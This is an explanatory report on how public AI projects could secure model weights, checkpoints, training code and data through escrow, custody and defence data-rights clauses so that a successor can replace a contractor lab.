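# Escrow and Government Custody of AI Model Weights and Training Code

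## What would have to be handed over, and what a successor would do with it

Training an AI model is long and costly, and it leaves the developer with a large body of files. These include the weights, which are the numbers that training sets and that anyone needs to run the model, and the code, data and records used to produce them. Escrow and government custody are two ways of putting a copy of these files beyond the developer's sole control. Software customers have long used escrow for source code, and armed forces have long bargained for the technical data for their equipment.

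The question of what to hand over is most pressing for a public project, meaning a national or international body that pays for and directs the development of AI models. Suppose the project has hired a private company, the contractor lab, and now wants to replace it, perhaps because the lab has failed, fallen behind or fallen out with the project. The lab holds nearly everything that a successor, either another company or a public team, would need to take over.

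There are three possible arrangements. Under escrow, the contractor lab deposits the material with a neutral third party, who releases it only on agreed conditions. Under custody, the government or the public project takes possession of the material, even if it is not yet allowed to use it freely. Under a service contract, the public project pays for access to a model, holds no copy, and relies on being able to switch suppliers if it has to.

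The US Department of Defense made such a switch in 2026. It had used Claude, Anthropic's model family, for classified work. Talks broke down because Anthropic would not lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the under secretary Emil Michael put the move to other vendors' models at about 90% complete in September. He said it had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute, to be "solely reliant on one model". By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The department had originally aimed to finish by the end of August, but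 was delayed because Claude was embedded in several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

Michael said the change had gone very well and that users liked the new models better, though he was speaking as an official of one side in a lawsuit. By his account, the department replaced Claude with other finished products, which it could do because OpenAI, Google and xAI had them to sell. A public project that has directed the development of its own model may find that nobody sells an equivalent, and would then have to continue the work or start again.

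### A copy, a right and an ability

A contract can secure a copy of a model, the right to use it, or the ability to use it without securing the other two.

A government can have the right to use software without having a copy of it. In US defence contracting, "data rights" are the government's licence to use, change and share a contractor's technical data and software. The standard clauses grant this licence but do not oblige the contractor to deliver anything, as the Department of Defense brochure *Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions* points out, so each contract must explicitly require delivery.

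A government can also hold a copy of data without the right to use it. Bowne and Holte, in *Acquiring Machine-Readable Data*, an article for the US Air Force's legal corps, note that the defence rules give licences in technical data and software but not in datasets. They cite a case in which the government claimed rights over a contractor's vendor lists and lost, because the court read "technical data" to mean recorded information of a scientific or technical nature. On that reading, a government could have a training set on its own disks but no licence to train on it, unless it had negotiated a special clause.

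A successor with a copy and the right to use it may still be unable to do so. Bowne and Holte advise contracting officers to demand data that is machine-readable, accessible and ready to use, since a contractor could otherwise deliver files that open only with a special key. They write that fixing badly prepared data can take nearly 80% of a project's development time. A successor would also need resources that no deposit contains, chiefly computing power and skilled people.

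Anyone planning a replacement also needs to know who may exercise the rights to the files. In guidance on intellectual property issued in August 2025, the Department of Defense tells AI programmes that will retrain models to settle how they will secure rights to training data, weights and supporting documentation. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, objects that the guidance never settles whether the retraining is to be done by the developer, the department, or a third company that may compete with the developer. A licence limited to the government's own staff would not allow a commercial successor to use the files it received.

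### The parts of a frontier model

What a successor might want from a lab at the frontier falls under nine headings.

- Weights are the numbers set in training. Loaded into the right software, they produce the model's answers.
- A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run. It holds the weights and also the optimizer state, which is the running record from which the training algorithm works out its next adjustment, along with the run's place in its data and schedule.
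- Training code and configuration define the model's architecture, spread the work over thousands of processors and fix settings such as the learning rate, the size of each adjustment.
- The data and the data pipeline are the text, images and other material the model trains on, and the software and records that collect, filter, mix and order it.
- Reinforcement-learning environments and graders are practice tasks, such as a piece of software with a bug to fix, and the programs or models that score each attempt. Later stages of training strengthen whatever behaviour scores well.
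- Evaluations are the tests by which a lab judges whether a new version is more capable than the last and safe to release.
- Serving software runs the finished model for its users. It includes the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers, and enough of the architecture to make sense of the weights.
- Logs record how training runs and experiments went, failed ones included.
- Documentation explains how the pieces fit together and why the staff built them that way.

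Published checklists cover much of this. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) presents the Linux Foundation's 17-item framework for grading openly released models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the items, which include preprocessing code, inference code, evaluation code and data, and "cards" describing the model and its data. The training code must include any code for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, while training logs are only recommended. A lab and its client could use the framework as a first draft of a deposit list. They would want to add a separate item for environments and graders, because reinforcement-learning code can't train a model without tasks to attempt and scores to learn from.

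### How large the material is

Take a model with one trillion parameters, each parameter being one of the numbers that make up the weights. Labs commonly store each in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, give the breakdown for a full checkpoint under mixed-precision training with Adam, a standard optimizer. The processors calculate with the 16-bit weights for speed. Adam meanwhile keeps a 32-bit master copy, so that very small values do not round away to zero, and two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. The sums are:

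- weights: 10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes
- master copy and two averages: 10¹² × (4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 12 terabytes
- full checkpoint: 2 + 12 = 14 terabytes

Other evidence supports the rule of 14 bytes a parameter. *FastPersist* (2024) gives the same figure, and *LLMTailor* (2025) puts a checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit model, or 14 bytes a parameter. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the rule predicts 2.45 terabytes, and *ExCP* (2024) reports a checkpoint of up to 2.3 terabytes. Checkpoint size depends on the training method, however. Checkpoints of the video model in *Goku* (2025) also include an averaged copy of the weights and the state of the random-number generators, while a lab that trains at lower precision would need less storage.

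The 14-terabyte checkpoint fits on one large hard disk, so storing a copy should not be difficult. Using it takes far more hardware. On processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the weights alone would fill 25 and the full checkpoint 175, with no memory left for calculations. Training a model of this size takes thousands of processors running for months.

Training data and logs are far larger, and their size can't be calculated from the number of parameters. Twenty trillion tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) at 4 bytes each take up 80 terabytes, not counting the raw pages, images and video that went into the pipeline. Saving many checkpoints also takes far more space than saving one. Sun and colleagues trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model further on medical papers, saving every 100 steps, and accumulated about 1.8 terabytes of checkpoints, although a single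 one takes only 112 gigabytes by the 14-byte rule. A contract requiring "all checkpoints" can therefore cover much more data than one requiring "the latest checkpoint".

### The four uses

How much of this a successor needs depends on whether it wants to run the existing model, fine-tune it (train it a little further on new material to change its behaviour), resume its training, or train the next model. In the table, "needed" means the successor would fail without the part or have to do costly work to rebuild it, and "helps" means the successor could manage without the part or find a substitute.

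| Part | Run the existing model | Fine-tune it | Resume its training | Train the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Needed | Needed | Needed | Helps |
| Optimizer state and rest of checkpoint | No | No | Needed | No |
| Training code and configuration | No | Helps | Needed | Needed |
| Data and data pipeline | No | Helps | Needed | Needed |
| Reinforcement-learning environments and graders | No | Helps | Needed if the run has reached that stage | Needed |
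| Evaluations | Helps | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Serving software | Needed | Needed | Needed if the run has reached the reinforcement-learning stage | Needed |
| Logs | No | Helps | Helps | Needed |
| Documentation | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Running the model requires the smallest deposit. A successor with enough processors can keep existing services going if it has the weights, the serving software and instructions for putting them together. It can use the old evaluations to check that the transplanted model behaves as it did before. This mostly gives the successor time, because a model that nobody can improve soon falls behind. Michael remarked that the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week.

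Fine-tuning keeps a model useful for longer, and defence buyers have given it the most thought. Trope counts nine references to retraining in the fifteen pages of the 2025 guidance. The twelve programme objectives quoted from it include retraining or tuning models on new data and keeping systems running without depending on the contractor, but none is clearly about building a next model. To fine-tune a model, a successor needs only the weights from the lab, and can use its own new data and a fresh optimizer. Sun and colleagues did roughly this with Llama and Qwen models, whose developers publish the weights, using public software and a cluster of eight processors. However, their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and a successor working at a hundred times that size would benefit from the lab's own training code. It would also need evaluations, because training for one purpose can damage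 a model's other abilities or its safeguards.

Missing material does the most harm when a successor tries to resume a training run. The optimizer state "cannot be omitted" if training is to restart successfully, according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026). Sun and colleagues report that resuming without it causes large spikes or noisy updates. They also stress the importance of the small configuration files that record the current step and learning rate. Without a record of the run's place in the training data, a successor may repeat or skip material.

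A checkpoint is also split across many files, because each processor writes its own fragment. A successor will almost certainly have a different number of processors in a different layout. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes software that re-divides the fragments as it loads them, including the data loader's half-filled text buffers and reading positions. A perfect copy of the checkpoint may be useless without such software, or if the successor's code builds the model in memory in a slightly different shape.

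A contractor lab would not have to create anything new to deposit a checkpoint. Meta's training of Llama 3 was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, nearly eight times a day, according to figures cited by Han and colleagues. Every large developer must therefore save and reload checkpoints routinely. A successor would also need the matching version of the code that wrote the checkpoint, so the two have to be handed over together. The period in which a checkpoint is useful is narrow, and it matters most if the lab drops out in the middle of a run, after months of computing.

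The order of importance is almost reversed when the successor wants to train the next model. The old optimizer state is worthless because its values are tied to the old model's individual parameters. The old weights are useful as a baseline for comparison and a source of training examples, but a successor could begin without them. The lab's pipeline, environments and graders, evaluations, training code, and logs of which ideas have already failed are hard to replace. Training a new model is also where the successor depends most on know-how that the lab's staff never wrote down. A contract that secures only the weights, the 2 terabytes that are easiest to hand over, leaves the public project dependent on its contractor for every model after the current one.

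## The case for escrow with a neutral agent

A lab has most reason to keep secret the material that a successor would most need to train the next model. Once the lab has given its client a copy, it cannot make the client's staff forget what they have read, and the client may later hire a competitor. But if the client has no access to the material, it cannot continue the work if the lab fails. Escrow is a compromise in which a neutral agent holds a copy and gives it to the client only after a release event, an agreed condition such as the lab's insolvency or failure to perform.

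Software developers and their customers have used escrow since the 1970s, according to *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* (2004), a trade-journal article on the website of the escrow company EscrowTech. A customer usually receives a program in compiled form, which a computer can run but programmers cannot easily change. Only the developer, who has the human-readable source code, can repair or update it. Customers worry that the developer will go bankrupt or drop the product, but the developer worries that the source code will leak if customers hold it. The article argues that a developer is better off leaving one copy with a specialist firm than giving copies to many customers, who have less reason to guard them. The customer loses little by leaving the source code in escrow, since it hardly needs the code while the developer is maintaining the program.

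EscrowTech has a commercial interest in escrow, but it concedes in its article that customers who can quickly switch to another product may not need it. The case for escrow is therefore stronger for a public project that relies on a purpose-built model than it was for the US Department of Defense, which used Claude.

AI customers also have a recent reason to worry about losing access. Anthropic suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models in 2026 after a US government decision. The law firm Bristows noted in its commentary, *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models*, that most AI vendors' standard terms leave the customer with all the risk of such an event.

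### What an escrow agreement contains

Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021) is a typical escrow contract for "software as a service", meaning a program that the vendor runs on servers and customers use over the internet. The vendor signs as depositor, the customer as beneficiary and Escrow London as agent. The agreement supplements the main service contract between vendor and customer.

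Within 20 business days of signing, the vendor must upload the source code and everything else needed to build the product. A form submitted with the first deposit lists the product's version, any passwords or encryption keys, the hardware and software needed to rebuild it, and the names and contact details of the staff who understand it. The vendor warrants that the deposit is sufficient to make, use and support the product. If the product contains another company's code, the vendor must get that company's written consent to the deposit, and the customer must obtain its own licence to the code after release.

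The vendor must make a new deposit after each product release. The parties also agree on a schedule for uploading source code and copying the customer's database.

The agent has narrow duties. It stores the material, keeps it confidential, and runs further tests only if one of the parties orders them. Even then, it does not warrant that the deposit is complete or usable. Its total liability is capped at a year's fees, it may do other business with either party, and it may end the agreement for any reason on 60 days' notice. The agent therefore provides storage and impartiality, but the customer still bears most of the risk.

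The service is cheap as a result. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from another escrow company, puts the usual price at £750 to £1,250 for set-up and £1,400 to £1,850 a year. Technical verification costs from £1,500 to more than £15,000. Escode recommends that the customer pay the annual fee, so that the protection continues if the vendor runs short of money. That advice makes sense under Escrow London's template, which lets the agent cancel the agreement over an unpaid bill and refuse to release anything until its fees are paid.

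On release, the customer gets a worldwide, irrevocable, sublicensable licence to use the material, but only to continue the benefits it had under the service contract. The vendor still owns the material, and the customer must keep it confidential. The template makes the licence royalty-free unless the service contract provides otherwise. But Morgan Lewis' *Contract Corner SaaS Escrow Considerations Part 2* (2017), a law firm's guide, notes that customers generally go on paying licence fees after a release and stop paying only for maintenance and support. Subscriptions to hosted software often combine licence and support fees in a single charge, so the contract should settle in advance what the customer will owe after a release.

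The timing of the licence matters because of bankruptcy law. In the United States, the trustee of a bankrupt company can reject its unfinished contracts, but Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a customer keep a licence to intellectual property. The EscrowTech article advises the vendor to grant the licence when the parties sign, because the customer can keep only a licence it held before the bankruptcy filing. Granting it then carries little risk for the vendor, because the agent still has the files.

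### Escrow for hosted software

A customer with only the source code could not restore an online service quickly, because it would have to rent servers, rebuild the program, connect its parts and load the data. Escrow for hosted software therefore covers the running environment too. Escode's list includes administrator credentials for the vendor's cloud accounts, frequent copies of the customer's data, and scripts that recreate the servers and their settings. Some customers also pay for a standby copy of the whole service.

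Under Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* (2020), written for the UK, the vendor deposits code, system images and deployment scripts, and copies the database to a server that the agent maintains. The customer would rebuild the service from these. Escrow London's US template adds the vendor's cloud credentials, and after release the customer may take over the accounts or copy their contents. That should be faster than rebuilding, but it depends on the cloud provider, which has not signed the agreement. The provider's own terms still apply, and Escrow London accepts no liability if the provider refuses access.

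In its marketing material, Escrow London describes a Middle Eastern airline whose booking-system vendor went bankrupt. The agent had been maintaining a replica of the system, which it kept running for three months before releasing the code, scripts and databases to the airline.

An agent could conceivably run a small standby service of this kind for a large AI model, since the weights of the trillion-parameter model described earlier fit on 25 processors. But nobody is likely to pay for thousands of idle processors in case a training run needs rescuing.

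### Data escrow accounts in US defence contracting

The US government has considered escrow as a way to obtain data from its contractors. The Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (April 2025) lists "data escrow accounts" among the tools for ordering such data. The owner of the data places it with an escrow agent under an agreement that sets when the government will receive it, for example after ten years or when the company goes out of business. The Guidebook adds that the escrow service will cost money.

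It recommends that programme staff estimate how likely they are to need a piece of data and what would happen if they lacked it. If they will probably never need it, but lacking it in an emergency would be catastrophic, they should consider an escrow account or a priced option, which is a right to buy the data later at an agreed price. Either way, the government avoids paying for full delivery at the outset.

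The Guidebook suggests that contractors may find escrow attractive in negotiations because it can ease the government's worries about obsolete or discontinued parts. The department often has to persuade companies to sell their data, since it cannot compel them. A contractor may also value its secrets most in the early years, when the government has little use for them. Escrow lets the contractor keep them during that time while protecting the government's access to them later.

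This reasoning suits a public project that trusts its contractor lab and wants protection in case the lab suddenly collapses. It suits a project less well if the project plans to invite competing bids every few years and so expects to need the material. For definite needs with known dates, the Guidebook advises ordering the data when awarding the contract.

### The same contract with a contractor lab

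A public project could use Escrow London's template as a first draft, naming the lab as depositor and itself as beneficiary. It would also want to identify the successor, or at least say how it will choose one.

The internet's domain-name system has arrangements of this kind. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates domain names, requires registry operators to deposit their records with escrow agents. Under a contract that ICANN (2019) published, a standby operator must run a failed registry's main functions if ICANN declares an emergency, and must keep up the escrow deposits while it does so. ICANN's (2024) rules for registrars, the companies that sell domain names, let an escrow agent release records to another designated party if ICANN and the registrar agree, and give ICANN the right to audit the agents. A lab's successor would have a much harder job than a standby registry operator,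 however, because domain records come in a standard format that other operators already know how to use.

The deposit list would cover the nine parts of a frontier model described earlier, including the environments and graders, which software templates do not mention. The lab would need the owners' consent to deposit any licensed datasets or purchased software. It would also list the staff who understand the system. The EscrowTech article suggests that customers hire a failed developer's former programmers, but this works only if the programmers have lost their jobs, and a lab that the project has replaced for falling behind may still employ its staff.

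Updates would need a different trigger. Under the template, the vendor deposits a complete new copy when it releases a new version. A training run can last for months before there is anything to release, and a lab that failed halfway through would leave an old model in escrow. ICANN's *Data Escrow Report* (2007) describes a better pattern, in which registries make occasional full deposits and add the changes every day. A lab might follow a schedule like this:

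| Material | When the lab would deposit it |
|---|---|
| Training code, configuration, pipeline software, environments and graders | Daily, by automatic upload |
| Weights, serving software and evaluations | At each release, including internal ones |
| Full checkpoint, with the matching code | At fixed intervals during a training run |
| Training data | Before each run, with later additions |
| Logs, documentation and staff list | Monthly |

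The volume of data is manageable if the agent deletes old checkpoints. Daily checkpoints of 14 terabytes each would total 1,260 terabytes over a 90-day run, but the agent would need only 28 terabytes to store the latest two. Sending one checkpoint over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three hours.

Choosing the agent is harder. With liability capped at a year's fees, an agent charging Escode's usual rates would owe less than £2,000 if it lost the deposit, however much the model had cost to train. A frontier lab would probably insist on a specialised agent with stronger obligations, which would charge much more. The agent's location matters too. Escrow London's US template excuses the parties if a new government prohibition prevents them from performing, so an order like the one behind Anthropic's suspension could also block a release. An international project might prefer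 an agent outside the lab's home country, but export controls could then rule out the deposit. The template forbids depositing arms-related material if releasing it to the customer would break US export law.

The licence would need the most rewriting. A right to continue the benefits of a service contract clearly covers running the existing model and probably covers fine-tuning it. Resuming an unfinished run or training the next model is harder to describe as continuing a benefit, unless the main contract defines the benefit as the whole development programme. The EscrowTech article notes that parties can widen the licence to cover enhancements, derivative works and outside contractors. A public project should ask for a licence that names all four uses and allows a commercial successor to exercise them. The lab will object to helping a competitor. One compromise would let the successor use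 the material only on the project's own models.

The template's termination clause would also have to change. Under it, the customer loses its claim to the deposit when the service contract ends, unless someone disputes the termination. A public project that dismissed its lab could therefore lose the material it needed to bring in a successor. The contract should make replacing the lab a release event, or keep the escrow in force until the successor has taken over.

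### Who offers to hold AI weights

Several escrow companies now sell "AI escrow". Escode's covers weights, training settings, hardware requirements, documentation of the training data, and the scripts that clean and process that data. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* starts at $599 a month for one application, plus a $499 set-up fee. It covers models, deployment settings, prompts, software agents and automated workflows, with daily updates. For $1,019 a month, Codekeeper also attempts up to four rebuilds a year. *Registrasoft*, a listing in Stanford's CodeX TechIndex, describes a Madrid firm that accepts AI models and datasets.

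These companies profit from persuading customers that they need escrow, and their products mostly suit businesses that have built something on top of another company's model. Codekeeper's page displays the names of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini, but its FAQ says customers cannot deposit the weights of a model they use through a provider. They can deposit their prompts, settings and any fine-tuned versions they own. Escode suggests including access keys where an application relies on an outside model, but a key is useless once the provider stops running the service. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* adds that depositors can include training data only if they have the right to deposit it.

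A contractor lab would not face the same obstacle with its own weights, because it owns them and would sign the agreement itself. But neither Escode nor Codekeeper lists optimizer state or reinforcement-learning environments, which a successor would need for further training. Neither company names a frontier lab that has deposited its weights.

Proposals from AI governance researchers are even scarcer, and the closest ones have other aims. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about commitments between states, proposes that the United States place money, assets or possibly computing power in escrow and recover them only if it keeps its promises about AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that encrypt weights during training, so that nobody can deploy the model until an oversight body supplies the key. This would restrain a lab, but a successor would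 need the encrypted file as well as the key to use the model.

*Proof of Retention*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would have labs regularly publish mathematical proofs that they still hold their archived weights. It presents this as safer than escrow because nobody makes a new copy. The lack of a new copy is a serious drawback for a public project, since the only copy would stay with the company the project was meant to replace.

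Some labs already leave copies of their models with another company. AWS's *Data protection* explains that Amazon Bedrock, a service offering many developers' models, copies each provider's inference and training software into accounts that the provider cannot enter. An answer on AWS's forum to the question *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible* quotes documentation that calls the place where providers upload their models an "escrow account". These accounts exist to serve the models while keeping customers' data private, and they give customers no right to receive the weights. But they show that some developers will entrust a model to a third party when it helps them sell it. A public project would also be asking for a promise that the third party will one day hand the model to somebody else.

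## The case for the government holding its own copy

Under escrow, a public project gets no files until a release event, and the contractor lab may dispute that one has happened. Custody removes the wait because the lab delivers its files as the work goes on. The project keeps them on its own machines, even if the contract limits what it may do with them for now.

A project that holds the files can also check whether they work. It can try to load a checkpoint the week it arrives, while the engineers who wrote the code are still under contract to explain it. US law gives government buyers recourse if such an inspection finds problems. The statute on technical data, as published on GovInfo, provides for remedies when a contractor's data are incomplete or inadequate, and for withholding payment when the contractor does not meet its delivery requirements.

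Custody also affects bargaining. Officials at the US Department of Defense (DoD) speak of "vendor lock" when an agency has chosen a supplier and then discovers that it lacks the data and rights to let anyone else compete. The DoD (2025) guidebook on intellectual property lists higher prices, less innovation and fewer chances to bring in other companies' technology among the likely results. If the government already holds the code and data for the next model, the lab knows that the government can take the work elsewhere, which can help the government in negotiations even if it never switches.

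The client has the most bargaining power before it signs, while several labs are still competing for the work. But under *Part 227* of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the US defence department's purchasing regulations, officials cannot make bidders give up rights in privately developed software as a condition of winning, with a few exceptions such as software that is already publicly available. They may still consider a bidder's restrictions on technical data when comparing bids. An article in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) recommends doing so before choosing the main contractor, though it acknowledges that nobody knows the design in much detail at that stage. An AI project would have the same difficulty, but it could at least ask each lab for terms on all nine parts of a frontier model.

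Under the test in *Part 227*, the expected savings from competition should exceed the price of any extra rights the government buys in data it already holds. Suppose a project pays its lab $2 billion a year and wants the right to bring in a competitor. It expects a rival bid to save 10% over a three-year contract, or $600 million. If a successor would spend $400 million getting started, the rights are worth at most $200 million by this test. This calculation leaves out the value of being able to continue if the lab collapses, which might matter more for a public project.

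### Aircraft the US military could not maintain alone

The department learned about vendor lock from its weapons programmes. In July 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that some programmes had run into trouble because the department lacked rights to technical data. The report, which Trope quotes at length, included as examples the C-17 and C-130J transport aircraft, the F-22 fighter, the AWACS radar aircraft and an armoured version of the Humvee.

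The Air Force wanted to be able to maintain the C-17 at government depots so that it could support the aircraft in a national emergency. It had not secured the necessary data rights when it bought the aircraft, and some of the main contractor's suppliers declined to provide the data. On other programmes, the services had to change their plans for finding new suppliers or inviting competing bids for spare parts. GAO traced the problems mainly to decisions the Defense Department made when it first bought the systems. The department's policies at the time did not require programme managers to work out what data they would need in the long term.

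Congress has since made that assessment compulsory for major weapon systems, under a provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Major weapon systems and subsystems*. According to Trope, the department's 2025 guidebook replaced guidance from 2001 that favoured acquiring only the intellectual property a programme absolutely needed. Trope describes the department as swinging slowly between asking for less and asking for more.

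Breaking Defense (2026) attributes current concerns about repairing and modifying the F-35 fighter to the proprietary nature of its technical data. The department left most of the responsibility for upkeep to the main contractor when it was developing the aircraft in the 1990s. Gebhardt finds that the availability of aircraft, ships and ground vehicles has fallen where the government has little access to technical data and relies more on contractors for maintenance. This is a correlation, and ageing fleets or parts shortages could explain some of it.

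The new policy has not stopped the department from buying systems without planning for the data and rights it will need. Tranquilli and Williams, who work at GAO, write that the department often fails to acquire the intellectual property it needs to operate and maintain its systems. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) reviewed four Air Force programmes and found that staff on three of them could not show how they had decided what data they needed. One of the four did not consistently include its planned licence rights in its contract requirements, because nobody had required its staff to take the relevant training.

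The C-17's maintenance data remain useful for as long as the aircraft flies, but the weights a public AI project would buy may lose most of their value within a year or two. So the closest equivalent to the missing maintenance data is the material for training the next model. If the experience with aircraft is any guide, a project that waits to ask for this material until it wants to replace its lab will find that the lab has little reason to agree.

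### How funding determines the licence

In US defence contracts, the government's default licence depends mainly on who paid to develop the software or data. The standard arrangements are:

- **Unlimited rights**, where the government paid for all the development. It may use and change the material and give it to anyone, for any purpose.
- **Government purpose rights**, where both sides paid. The government may share the material with other contractors for government work, but not for commercial use. Under the standard clause this lasts five years unless the parties agree on another period, and the government then gets unlimited rights.
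- **Restricted rights** in software, or **limited rights** in technical data, where the company paid for everything. The material mostly has to stay inside the government.
- **A specially negotiated licence**, on whatever terms the parties agree. For data to support major weapon systems, the law tells the department to prefer this kind wherever practicable.

These categories would determine what a successor could do with a model. Under the form in *Part 227*, an outside company that receives restricted-rights software must promise to use it only for a named contract. It may not enhance or reverse-engineer the software, or use a program on more than one computer at a time. A successor bound by those terms could not fine-tune a model, or run one too large for a single server, such as the trillion-parameter model described earlier, whose weights fill 25 processors.

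Government purpose rights would suit most public projects better. They would let a commercial successor use the material for the project's work but not sell the old lab's technology to its own customers. That is close to the compromise suggested earlier for escrow licences.

The funding test is hard to apply to software that mixes old and new work. Officials are supposed to apply it to the smallest part of the software they can practicably separate, perhaps a single subroutine. The government can therefore end up with broad rights in most of a system but narrow rights in a few essential pieces, which the department calls "Swiss cheese" data rights. The government then cannot give a competitor the complete system, even if it paid for most of it.

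Any established lab would bring data filters, training software and many graders that predate the contract. It would also keep developing tools with its own research budget, which does not count as government funding even when the government reimburses part of it through overheads. A successor could therefore have full rights to use a model's weights without any right to use the software that selected the model's training data.

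The weights raise a different problem because nobody can divide them into publicly and privately funded parts. If a lab trains a model at its own expense and the project then pays for further training, that training may change every weight slightly. The two sides could argue over whether this is mixed funding or merely the customisation of a commercial product. They would do better to settle the licence for the weights in the contract than to rely on a test designed for subroutines.

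The funding test does not apply to commercial products. The government normally takes commercial software under the licence the vendor offers the public, and must negotiate for anything more. It cannot make the vendor hand over technical information that ordinary customers do not receive, except records of modifications made at government expense. A lab that sells access to a closely related model would therefore have a strong reason to argue that the project's model is commercial too.

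The defaults may also not apply. The department buys much of its new technology through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from the ordinary purchasing regulations. Its guidebook warns that these carry no automatic data rights, so the parties must specify every right they want in the agreement. According to Trope, Anthropic's July 2025 contract, worth up to $200 million, was one of these agreements. A public project outside the US defence system would also start with no defaults, though it could copy any of the American clauses.

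### Getting the files delivered

The guidebook calls the government's rights "useless without delivery", even where the government was the only investor. Officials secure delivery by listing each item, its format and its due date in an attachment to the contract. *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*, a note by the law firm Burr & Forman on the department's new data manual, advises tying every item and its licence to a specific line of the contract. The government also has to pay for packaging the files, even those it paid to develop.

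Under *Part 227*, planners should try to list everything needed to rebuild the software from its source code, test it, install it on the relevant hardware and support it throughout its life. When they negotiate for delivery, the delivered software should not depend on outside software unless the contract supplies it or the government can buy it commercially. For an AI model, "rebuild" would have to mean resuming or repeating the training, so the list would also need to include the data, the environments and the optimizer state.

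A project that is unsure what it will need can postpone part of the decision. The main ways to do this differ in how much the parties agree on at the start.

| Method | What the parties settle at signing | When the government can call for the files | Main weakness for an AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular order | Items, prices and dates | On the agreed dates | It may pay for files it never uses |
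| Deferred delivery | Items | Until two years after it accepts everything else, or after termination if that is later | A failing lab may be unable to deliver |
| Deferred ordering | No particular items | Until three years after the same point | It gets only what the lab generated under the contract |
| Priced option | Items and price | Until the option expires | The lab may charge for the option as well as the files |
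| "Springing" licence | The date or event that widens the government's rights | The licence does not itself bring any files | It is worthless unless the project also orders delivery |

Deferred ordering looks like the best bargain because officials can ask for data they had not thought of when they signed, and the contractor can charge only for converting, copying and delivering it. The statute allows six years to order technical data, but the text of *Part 227* allows three, so a project using such a clause should state the period in its own contract.

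The larger problem is that deferred ordering covers only data "generated in the performance of the contract", which excludes the lab's older tools. The government also can't recover data the lab has deleted, even if the clause entitles it to that data. A lab that saves its training state several times a day will overwrite most of those checkpoints, and may delete failed experiments to save space. A project relying on deferred ordering would also need a clause specifying what the lab must keep.

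A springing licence postpones the government's right to use the files, but not their delivery. A former version of the statute, reproduced by NDIA, an association of defence companies, allowed contracts to set a date after which the government could use the delivered data for any of its purposes. Officials could negotiate a period of up to seven years.

A public project could combine regular delivery with a springing licence. The lab would deliver code, weights and checkpoints from the beginning, but the project's staff could at first only store and test them. When the project replaced the lab, the licence would widen to cover all four uses, by the project or its chosen successor. This would give the lab much of the legal protection of escrow without requiring anyone to release the files. The parties could still disagree over whether the wider licence had begun, but the project would already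 have the files.

Having the files does not settle such disputes in the government's favour. When a contractor claims that its data carry restrictions, the department must respect the claim until the dispute is over, even if the claim proves unjustified. The guidebook adds that these disputes often take a long time. A project that needs to resume training within weeks should therefore have the lab list its restrictions before signing, and should challenge the doubtful ones then.

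Labs object to this arrangement because the client's staff can still read the files, even though a springing licence limits what they may do with them. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) draws on interviews about AI firms' dealings with the department. The great majority of interviewees were uncomfortable with any customer that could use their intellectual property as freely as defence data rights allow. The study notes that officials sometimes ask for too many rights because they are unsure what they will need and want to avoid vendor lock. If the best labs refuse to bid, the project could end up with a second-rate model, even if it holds a complete copy.

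The department's guidebook recommends modular designs as a middle course between buying everything and buying nothing. A company can keep the inner workings of its most valuable component secret, as long as the connections to it are documented well enough for another supplier to build a replacement. This might work for a grader, which takes in an attempt and gives out a score. The training code would be harder to keep secret, because the successor's engineers would have to change it to build anything new.

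### What the department wants from AI contracts

The department applied these ideas to AI in its August 2025 guidance, a supplement to the guidebook. The objectives Trope quotes from the guidance include retraining models, avoiding "vendor lock", letting the government or outside partners modify a system, and transferring capabilities to other government platforms, outside companies or allied countries. They also include protecting privately developed technology and balancing the rights against their cost.

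To support these aims, the supplement defines a category called "model data", which covers a model's weights, biases and other parameters, along with its "features", the input variables it can use. The department says that model data determine whether it can maintain and retrain a model and modify its behaviour. A named category is helpful because a contract that lists weights as a deliverable avoids the kind of argument over "technical data" that the government lost in the vendor lists case.

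The definition seems to have been written for older kinds of machine learning, since developers of large language models do not usually select features by hand. It would clearly cover weights, and perhaps some training settings. The supplement's advice on retraining also covers training data and documentation, but none of the passages Trope quotes mentions optimizer state, environments or graders. A contract based on those passages would work well for running and fine-tuning a model, but a public project would have to add most of what a successor needs to train the next one.

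The supplement also recognises that the department may buy AI as a service, which it says "may add complexity". Trope explains that a service customer may be unable to do anything to the model directly unless the contract gives it remote access or lets its staff into the place where the model runs. Without such access, a right to retrain the model would be of little use.

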